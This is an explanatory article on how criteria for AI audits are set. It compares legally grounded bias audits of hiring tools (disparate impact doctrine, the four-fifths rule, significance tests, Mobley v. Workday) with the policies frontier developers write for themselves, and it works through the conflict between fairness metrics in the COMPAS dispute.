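# Legal nondiscrimination standards and developer-set capability thresholds as criteria for AI audits

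## What an audit criterion is and who can write one

In an audit, a qualified person compares something with a standard and reports how well it matches. Accountants audit financial statements, and inspectors audit food plants and aircraft makers. Over the past decade, lawmakers, companies and researchers have extended the practice to artificial intelligence.

An audit criterion is the standard against which an auditor compares what is being audited. Auditors who look for discrimination in hiring or lending software take their criteria from civil rights law, statistics and the rules of each sector. Reviewers of the most capable general-purpose models mostly check whether the company that built the model, called a frontier developer, followed its own policy. Legal criteria therefore look external and settled, while company-written ones look too weak for a real audit. Whether either impression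 is right depends on what a criterion has to do and who may write one.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants have the most exact vocabulary for describing audits. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for checks on anything other than past financial figures, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law. Each check has a subject matter (the thing examined), criteria (the benchmarks for measuring or evaluating it), evidence, and a written report of the auditor's conclusion. It involves at least three parties: the party responsible for the subject matter, the auditor, and the intended users (the people the auditor expects to rely on the report).

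The IAASB calls this work "assurance" and keeps "audit" for financial statements. Writers on AI use the terms less consistently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks on what a system does and "assurance" for checks that also cover the process behind it, but other proposals for AI audits cover both the system's behavior and the process.

A worked case shows how the criterion differs from the numbers around it. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a résumé-screening program sends 80 of the men and 30 of the women to interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. The impact ratio is a metric, the quantity that the auditor measures. A threshold is the level at which the quantity starts to matter, and for impact ratios US practice often puts it at 0.8. The criterion is the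 standard that gives the level its meaning, and different criteria give the same 0.75 very different meanings:

- Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb among US enforcement agencies, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. That can matter in court, because US law can condemn a neutral practice for its unequal effects.
- Under New York City's Local Law 144, whose rules on automated hiring tools took effect in July 2023, 0.75 is a number to publish. The tool does not have to pass.
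- Under the criteria that one auditing firm wrote for the same New York law, a ratio below 0.8 obliges the company to explain why the group is at a disadvantage.

Reviews of frontier models have the same structure. The share of hacking exercises a model completes is a metric. The level of hacking skill at which a developer promises stronger safeguards is a capability threshold. The criterion is the developer's safety framework, the published policy that contains this promise.

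Choosing the metric is part of writing the criterion. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. The two evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same shop.

### What makes a criterion suitable

An auditor who follows the IAASB standard has to judge the criteria before accepting the work. Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

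- Relevance: the results help the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: the results omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. A bias audit that counted only the applicants who finished an online assessment would miss anyone whom the assessment drove away.
- Reliability: different auditors, working in similar circumstances, reach reasonably consistent results.
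- Neutrality: the results are free from bias. A developer that selected only tests its model was sure to pass would fail here.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand the results.

Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as audit criteria. For example, "Our system treats applicants fairly" cannot serve as a criterion until someone specifies which applicants, what treatment and what data. Auditors use professional judgment to decide how much weight to give each characteristic of a criterion. Criteria that suit a regulator may not suit a wider audience.

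If the criteria are unsuitable and nobody will change them, the auditor must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An auditor who discovers the problem during the engagement must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or decline to give one. Criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are also unsuitable for one that promises less certainty. However, the auditor may report on the part of the subject for which suitable criteria exist.

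The IAASB allows criteria to come from law, from recognized expert bodies that follow a transparent process, from groups with no such process, from scholarly publications, or from firms that sell them. It also allows criteria written for a single engagement. None of this excludes the audited company as an author. In many engagements that company also does the measuring, and the auditor checks its work.

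The burden of proof depends on who wrote the criteria. An auditor may presume that criteria set in law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, and may presume the same of criteria from recognized expert bodies if they meet the users' needs. The auditor has to examine a company's own criteria, which are unsuitable if they would produce a misleading report. The intended users must be able to see the criteria, and if the criteria serve a special purpose, the report must warn readers of that. The auditor should also consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias they leave. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria.

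The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, calls a review against a company's own standards an "assessment" rather than an audit, and considers it less rigorous than an audit against third-party standards. Their evidence comes from privacy settlements, in which the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy program. One such assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly during a period when courts ruled against the company in cases suggesting violations of federal wiretapping law.

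The case is a fair warning, but it does not show that authorship of the criterion was the cause, because Google also had to arrange the review itself. The definition of an audit is also unsettled. The same German Marshall Fund paper quotes a definition from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a standards body, in which a software audit is an independent evaluation of conformance to regulations, standards, and "plans, specifications, and procedures", the last three of which companies usually write themselves.

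### Criteria for auditing an algorithm

BABL AI, a for-profit company that has audited hiring tools under the New York law since 2022, wrote its own criteria for that law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024), written by the company's staff, describes its method, the criterion audit. This is an independent outside evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or other normative framework. The system must meet every criterion, and each criterion must be observable or verifiable, and clear enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence.

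Lam and colleagues want the criteria to be public, the auditors to be accredited, and the results to be at least partly published. The IAASB is less strict about criteria and lets an auditor show them to the intended users alone.

An auditor can gather evidence by testing the system itself, called direct assessment, or by checking the quality of tests the company ran, called indirect verification. Indirect verification costs less for a company with many algorithms but gives less protection against rubber-stamping. The firm chose it for the New York law. The auditor first learns how the tool works, then reviews the company's documents and forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor next verifies the company's work, for instance by watching the company rerun a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report on whether the tool met each criterion and issues a certificate stating the outcome.

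There are 14 main criteria. Eight concern the statistical analysis, and many of their sub-criteria require reasons as well as numbers. The company must justify what it counts as a positive outcome, because an analysis of who got an interview may look quite different from an analysis of who got the job. It must disclose which settings of the tool affect the outcome. If it leaves out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, it must explain why and still report that group's size and selection rate.

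Local Law 144 explicitly requires only the statistical analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other six criteria because they think numbers alone leave out much of how bias arises. Three concern governance, such as whether someone at the company is accountable for bias and can influence changes to the product, and three concern the company's own assessment of its risks.

Even here, where a legislature called for the audit, the auditors wrote much of the criterion. Another firm could write a shorter list and still satisfy the law. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing stops an auditor from making the audit easy to pass to win clients, or a company from shopping around for a favorable opinion. They disclose a commercial interest in the spread of audits, but here they are describing a weakness in their own trade.

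### Compliance and adequacy

Imagine a factory whose written fire plan calls for monthly extinguisher checks, two unlocked exits and a drill every spring. An inspector goes through the records, tries the doors and finds that the factory has followed the plan. But the owner wrote the plan when the building held bricks, and the building now holds solvents. It has no sprinklers, so a fire would spread through it in minutes.

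The inspector has carried out a compliance review, which checks whether an organization did what its plan says. An adequacy review checks whether following the plan would keep the risk acceptably low. The factory passes one review and fails the other, and the findings do not contradict each other.

An adequacy review also needs a criterion. The inspector can't call the fire plan inadequate without some idea of how much fire risk is acceptable, and somebody has to supply that idea. Auditors who review adequacy instead of compliance therefore still face the question of who writes the standard, though the standard is more general.

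The five characteristics of suitable criteria concern only whether the audit's results inform the reader. A lax criterion can produce results that are informative enough if the report makes clear how little the criterion requires.

Legal criteria can be inadequate in the same way. An employer in New York can comply with Local Law 144 by having a tool audited within the year before using it and publishing a summary of the audit, however low the impact ratios are. Lam and colleagues complain that the law does not require companies to systematically address the bias an audit finds. Audits can also entrench a weak standard. The German Marshall Fund paper warns that companies may put their effort into meeting whatever standard auditors use and have little reason to exceed it.

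### Two audit communities

Bias auditors measure whether a system's outcomes differ between groups that the law protects. They audit software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or makes similar decisions about people. Some are consultants hired by companies, some are academics, and some are journalists who test a product without the maker's help. Large accounting firms such as KPMG and Deloitte also market algorithm audits. Much of the auditors' vocabulary, including the term "impact ratio", comes from employment law. According to Lam and colleagues, algorithm auditors learn largely on the job.

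Evaluators of frontier models ask whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or might itself behave in ways its developer did not intend. These evaluators include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR, which has reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and typically worked under confidential contracts that varied from job to job. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organizations that do such evaluations, want auditors to measure developers against the developers' own policies, regulation and industry best practice.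 They also want auditors to be able to define criteria themselves instead of only validating an approach the company has already chosen.

Agreed standards are also scarce elsewhere in AI auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of whole AI systems rather than models alone. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and together the documents aimed to assess 33 different qualities. Aerospace auditors, by contrast, work from published industry standards. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying an existing one, and the search favored academic databases, so the figures describe research better than commercial practice. Still, Davis and colleagues conclude that most of what they found resembles evaluation more than formal audit.

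### Three questions about any criterion

Where there is no agreed standard, a reader of an audit report has to examine the criterion as well as the result. The main questions are who wrote the criterion, who can change it, and who can dispute it.

The factory's owner wrote the fire plan and can rewrite it on the morning of the inspection. Workers may never see a copy, and a worker who thinks the plan is too weak has nowhere to complain. If the inspector used a city fire code instead, a council would have written it and would have to vote to change it, and the worker could speak at a hearing or perhaps go to court.

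The author of a criterion does not always control whether it is enforced. An agency can stop enforcing a criterion that a legislature wrote, and a regulator can hold a company to a policy that the company wrote and published itself. The third question concerns contestability, meaning how far people other than the author can learn of a criterion, challenge it, and get it changed or enforced. This is separate from the question of who has the right to set criteria, and a criterion can do well on one and badly on the other. If an elected council passed a fire code but the city never published it, the code would have a legitimate author but would not help the worker.

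## Disparate impact: the legal test for discrimination without intent

Bias auditors in the United States take much of their method from disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. They usually use only the doctrine's first stage, a comparison of selection rates. In court, an employer can still win after that comparison shows unequal rates.

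### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress did not mention unequal effects in the original text, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which helps administer Title VII, came to treat neutral hiring requirements as unlawful if they had a demonstrable racial effect and no convincing business purpose.

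The Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971) made a similar view binding on employers. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs it had previously given only to white employees. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, which the Court traced to the inferior education they had received in segregated schools. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the company even paid two-thirds of the cost of its employees' high school training.

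The Court unanimously ruled against the company anyway. It held that good intentions do not make hiring procedures lawful if they act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to the ability to do the job. Duke Power had never properly studied whether its requirements predicted performance. A vice president testified that the company had adopted them because it expected them to improve the workforce. Employees with no diploma and no test score continued to do the same jobs satisfactorily. But the Court also said that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job or require employers to prefer less qualified applicants.

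In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other staff were white. The Court held that this comparison was not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance. The employer needed only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification failed.

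With the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress overrode the second holding and put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, but it kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. The Act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, codifying a criterion that an agency had proposed and a court had adopted twenty years earlier. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, recounts this history in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office wrote the opinion to argue that the EEOC's version of the doctrine is unconstitutional, but nobody disputes the statutory wording it quotes.

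Since 1991, a disparate impact case under Title VII has had three steps:

1. The plaintiff demonstrates that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. The plaintiff demonstrates that another practice would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

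An employer that fails at the second step loses, and the court never reaches the third.

### Showing that a practice caused the disparity

Suppose an employer screens résumés with software, gives a written test, holds interviews, and ends up hiring few women. A plaintiff has to find the stage at which women dropped out and measure the gap there, rather than rely on the final figure alone. As an exception, the 1991 Act lets a court treat a process as a single practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This exception could matter for software that combines dozens of inputs into one score.

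The Supreme Court put more weight on causation in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a dispute over where Texas awarded tax credits for low-income housing. The Court extended disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. It therefore called for a "robust" causality requirement, so that defendants would not be held liable for racial disparities they did not create. The Court feared that defendants might otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

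Although Duke Power had not created the segregated schools, this ruling is consistent with Griggs if the disparity in question is the one in hiring. Unequal schooling had put Black applicants at a disadvantage, but the company's own requirements led to their rejection for work that people without diplomas were already doing. The Office of Legal Counsel words the requirement more strictly. It says a plaintiff must show that the practice itself, and not external factors, caused the disparity. That could defeat a case much like Griggs, depending on what counts as an external factor.

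### Business necessity

Title VII defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity". In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) reduces the question to whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to automated hiring.

Employers usually answer that question with a validity study. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, describe three kinds. In the version that the EEOC (2024) publishes among its regulations, they are:

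- Criterion-related: data show that scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance. An employer might compare a résumé model's scores for past hires with their later sales.
- Content: the test is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct: the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job, such as spatial reasoning for a crane operator.

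The guidelines also warn that evidence that justifies using a procedure as a pass/fail screen may not justify using it to rank people. This matters for software that sorts applicants, because a model might reliably identify those who could not do the job and still be no better than chance at ordering the rest.

The required strength of the evidence is disputed. In Griggs, the Supreme Court required a "manifest relationship" between the requirement and the job. As part of a federal retreat from the doctrine since 2025, the Office of Legal Counsel considers it enough for a practice to be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It would also presume that many common requirements are job related, including high school graduation, one of the two requirements that Duke Power could not justify. Courts do not have to follow the office's reading, and private plaintiffs and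 state agencies can still bring cases.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

A less discriminatory alternative is another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity. An employer that has proved business necessity can still lose if it refuses to adopt one.

The guidelines and the statute make different parties responsible for finding alternatives. Under the guidelines, an employer that conducts a validity study should look for alternatives as part of it and, if two procedures are "substantially equally valid", use the one with less adverse impact. Under the statute, the plaintiff has to find the alternative and prove that it would work. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the plaintiff must prove that it would work "just as well", taking cost and other burdens into account.

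The difference in wording could decide a case about software. Suppose the scores from an employer's résumé model correlate at 0.30 with later job performance, and the model has an impact ratio of 0.75. A second model, trained on the same data, has a correlation of 0.29 and an impact ratio of 0.92. An employer following the guidelines could well conclude that the models are substantially equally valid and switch to the second. A court that required the alternative to perform just as well might let the employer keep the first.

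A developer can look for such alternatives at little expense by training many versions of a model and comparing them, but rejected applicants would need the model and its training data to do the same. Whether they reach the third step may depend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties must hand over evidence.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The four-fifths rule, from the 1978 guidelines, helps only with the first step. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact (their term for disparate impact).

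Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. When an employer has not kept the required records and the group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

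The agencies also look first at what they call the bottom line, and if the whole hiring process shows no adverse impact, they usually don't challenge its separate stages. But the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that the bottom line is no defense to a claim about a single stage. The state agency in that case had used a written exam that Black candidates passed at about 68% of the white rate, and had then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. An employer whose recruiters compensate for a skewed résumé screen could therefore still face a claim about the screen.

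A significance test measures how surprising a gap would be if both groups really had the same chance of selection. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants with selection rates p₁ and p₂, and an overall selection rate p, one common version is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The result, z, is the gap measured in standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a grand jury selection case, the Supreme Court remarked that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Lower courts have since used similar levels in employment cases.

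The ratio and the significance test can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is below four-fifths. The overall selection rate is 8 in 20, or 0.4, so z is the 0.2 difference in rates divided by √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2), which is about 0.9. Chance would often produce a gap that large. If one offer had gone to a woman instead of a man, both rates would have been 40% and the ratio would have been 1.

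Now suppose a large platform selects 50% of 50,000 men and 49% of 50,000 women. The ratio is 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold. But z is 0.01 divided by √(0.495 × 0.505 × 0.00004), or about 3.2, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 tries. The platform would have selected 500 more women at the men's rate.

The earlier example of a résumé screen that chose 80 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women falls in between. Its ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only about 1.7. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would stay at 0.75 and z would rise to about 5.4.

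| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 80 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 1.7 | Yes | No |
| 800 of 2,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 25,000 of 50,000 | 24,500 of 50,000 | 0.98 | 3.2 | No | Yes |

Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and more than 99% of white officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that this statistically significant gap was enough for the first step of the disparate impact test and declined to require that the gap also be large in practical terms. The impact ratio would have been a poor guide in this case because it compares pass rates. If 99% of one group and 98% of another pass a test, the ratio is 0.99, but the second group fails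 twice as often.

Neither measure works well at every scale. With a million applicants in each group and selection rates near 50%, a gap of 0.14 percentage points is statistically significant, so an audit of a very large hiring platform would find significant differences almost everywhere. A serious problem could go undetected in a small employer's data. If an auditor reports the selection rates, the number of applicants, the ratio and the significance test, readers can see which situation applies.

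### European law without a cut-off

European Union law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination, but no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Two directives from 2000, one on race and one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment, define it in nearly the same way. It occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the measure has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. EU law on sex discrimination has a matching definition.

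Claimants may use statistics but do not always need them. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that mounted its meters about six meters high in a mostly Roma district and less than two meters high elsewhere. The Court held that inequality does not have to be serious or especially obvious to count as a particular disadvantage.

Judges sometimes weigh percentages. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look large enough by itself to show disparate impact, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted and counted, but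 upheld the rule as justified.

EU law also allocates the burden of proof differently from American law. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must justify the practice, including by showing that it was necessary. A practice is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the defendant must address alternatives that an American plaintiff would have to prove. An auditor can still calculate an impact ratio for a European employer, but EU law sets no ratio at which the employer passes.

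### What an auditor can establish

Competent auditors who use the same applicant records and the same definition of selection will calculate the same impact ratio. The first step of the American test is therefore close to what the IAASB means by a reliable criterion, though someone must still decide which stage of hiring to measure and whether that stage caused the gap. The business necessity test is less reliable, because careful lawyers can disagree about whether a correlation of 0.15 between a model's scores and job performance justifies the screen.

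An impact ratio therefore cannot by itself establish or rule out unlawful discrimination. A screen with a ratio of 0.75 may be lawful if it predicts performance well and no equally good alternative exists. A screen with a ratio of 0.85 may be unlawful if the gap is statistically significant and the scores are unrelated to the job. New York City's bias audits require impact ratios but omit the other two steps of the legal test. Selection rates also do not show whether a tool makes more mistakes about one group, which error-rate metrics measure.

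An auditor can still gather evidence for the later steps. The auditor can check whether a validity study covers the job and supports the way the employer uses the scores, and list the alternative models the developer tested, with each one's accuracy and impact ratio. BABL AI's criteria partly address these steps by requiring an explanation for any ratio below 0.8. In court, the employer would have to prove its explanation, and the plaintiff could challenge it. An audit has no opposing side, so a weak explanation may stand unless the auditor is willing to reject it.

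### Correcting a disparity

An employer whose audit finds a racial disparity can't simply correct the results by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a written exam for promotion. On the captain's exam, 37.5% of Black candidates and 64% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

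The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. Discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination. The city could have justified it only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court agreed that the pass rates were enough for the first step of such a case. But the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job related or that the city had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and it had neither. An employer therefore cannot cancel a completed selection because of an impact ratio alone.

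The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A vendor that added points to one group's résumé scores to raise the impact ratio would risk a claim under that provision.

Employers have more freedom before they use a test. The Court said in Ricci that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. A developer could rely on this to compare several models before release and choose the one with the smallest disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, that view would make it risky to choose a model because of its impact ratio, even though an employer is liable under the third step of the statute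 for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. Ricci did not settle whether disparate impact doctrine is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, is the leading test of disparate impact doctrine against an AI vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and received no offers. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

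Workday argued that the employment laws did not apply to it because it was not the applicants' employer. In July 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software, and the laws count an employer's agent as an employer. Mobley still had to prove his allegations.

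The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency cited its own guidance on adverse impact in automated hiring, which it later deleted. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) described how existing Title VII requirements may apply to AI selection tools.

On May 16, 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could choose to join. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* reports that the court treated the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a "unified policy". At that stage of the case, this policy met the requirement that a disparate impact claim identify a particular practice.

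The age claim does not come under Title VII, and the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, expressly exclude age discrimination. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act gives employers an easier defense, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the act does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims at all, a reading that two federal appeals courts had already adopted.

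In their third amended complaint, the plaintiffs added an allegation that hiring tools can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave and then screen people out. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that the court let this allegation stand but dismissed one plaintiff's claim of disparate impact by race.

By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs were also seeking nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. On November 10, Workday asked the court to refuse the classes and break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's two filings, in which most of the arguments concern the first step of the test:

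- The practice: Workday says the plaintiffs are challenging three separate features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself.
- Causation: Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
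- The disparity: Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data it had handed over contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

It matters whether a court looks at one policy or at hundreds of employers, because pooling employers can produce a disparity that exists at none of them. Suppose employer A accepts half of its applicants, 100 of them over 40 and 400 younger. Employer B accepts a tenth, from 400 applicants over 40 and 100 younger. Within each company, older and younger applicants have the same chance. Together, the two companies accept 90 of 500 older applicants and 210 of 500 younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.43 that comes entirely from where people applied. Pooling can also hide a real disparity if the tool favors older applicants at one employer and younger ones at another. An auditor of a hiring platform therefore needs to know applicants'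 ages and has to separate the employers before drawing any conclusion about the software.

As of early December 2026, the court had not ruled on Workday's two requests or decided whether any of the features causes a disparity. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

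## Fairness metrics and why they cannot all be satisfied

A hiring tool could select 40% of men and 40% of women, a perfect impact ratio, while picking the most qualified men and choosing women at random. Auditors use other fairness metrics, which are statistical definitions of equal treatment between groups, to detect problems that selection rates don't show. The most common metrics conflict, so a tool can pass one and fail another on the same data.

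### Four common metrics

Suppose a tool flags defendants it predicts will commit another crime. Two years later, an auditor can count four kinds of people in each group: those the tool flagged who reoffended (true positives, TP), those it flagged who did not (false positives, FP), those it cleared who did not reoffend (true negatives, TN), and those it cleared who did (false negatives, FN).

| Metric | Quantity that must be equal across groups | Plain reading |
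|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | The tool flags the same share of each group. |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the people who do not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags the same share in each group. |
| Equal false negative rates | FN / (FN + TP) | Of the people who do reoffend, the tool misses the same share in each group. |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the people the tool flags, the same share reoffends in each group. |

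Demographic parity means an impact ratio of 1. The last row is the positive predictive value (PPV). Calibration, a related metric for scores, requires, for example, that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

A "positive" result means that the tool predicted the outcome it was built to detect, which can be good or bad for the person. In criminal risk assessment, a false positive may keep a harmless defendant in jail. In hiring, a false positive gives an unsuitable applicant an interview, while a false negative denies one to a suitable applicant, so job applicants have more reason to care about false negative rates.

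*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) argues that each metric also carries an assumption about which inequalities are acceptable. An auditor who insists on demographic parity assumes that recorded outcomes do not justify unequal selection rates, perhaps because the records are biased or reflect past injustice. An auditor who compares error rates treats the recorded outcomes as correct, and so accepts the status quo that produced them. Calibration measures whether a score means the same thing for every group, and has less to do with who should bear the burdens.

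### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica accused it of racial bias. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk" and looked for new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations.

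| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation largely on the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been scored as low risk.

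Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the right test was predictive parity. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again, so a higher-risk score predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analyzed the same records and confirmed both this similarity and the gap in error rates. The gap persisted at the higher cutoff that some critics of ProPublica's analysis preferred.

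*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in ProPublica's data had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not settle the dispute.

Each side was right by its own metric. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who sees only the score needs to know how often people with that score reoffend.

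### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' metrics are linked by arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That gives TP = (1 − FNR) × pN. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags a share FPR of them, so FP = FPR × (1 − p)N. From the definition of PPV, FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the first two expressions into the third and solving for FPR gives:

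FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 600 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 210 of them. Since only 60% of the people it flags reoffend, it must flag 350 in total. The other 140 are false positives among the 300 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.47. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3, so 180 people reoffend and the tool flags 126 of them. It must flag 210 people in total, so 84 of the 420 people who do not reoffend are false positives, a rate of 0.20.

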